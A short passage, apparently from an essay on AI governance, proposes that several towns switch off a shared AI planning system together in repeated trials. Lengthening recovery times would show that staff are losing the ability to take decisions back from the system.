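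If only one town switched off its AI system for a trial, it could pass by borrowing planners from its neighbours, which would not be possible if the same system failed everywhere. Several towns would therefore have to switch off together, and a national government would need to run similar trials in services that share the same experts. Repeating the trials every few years would show whether recovery was becoming slower. If staff needed seven months to catch up in one trial and eleven in the next, the towns would be losing their ability to take decisions back, even if the AI system's work had improved.
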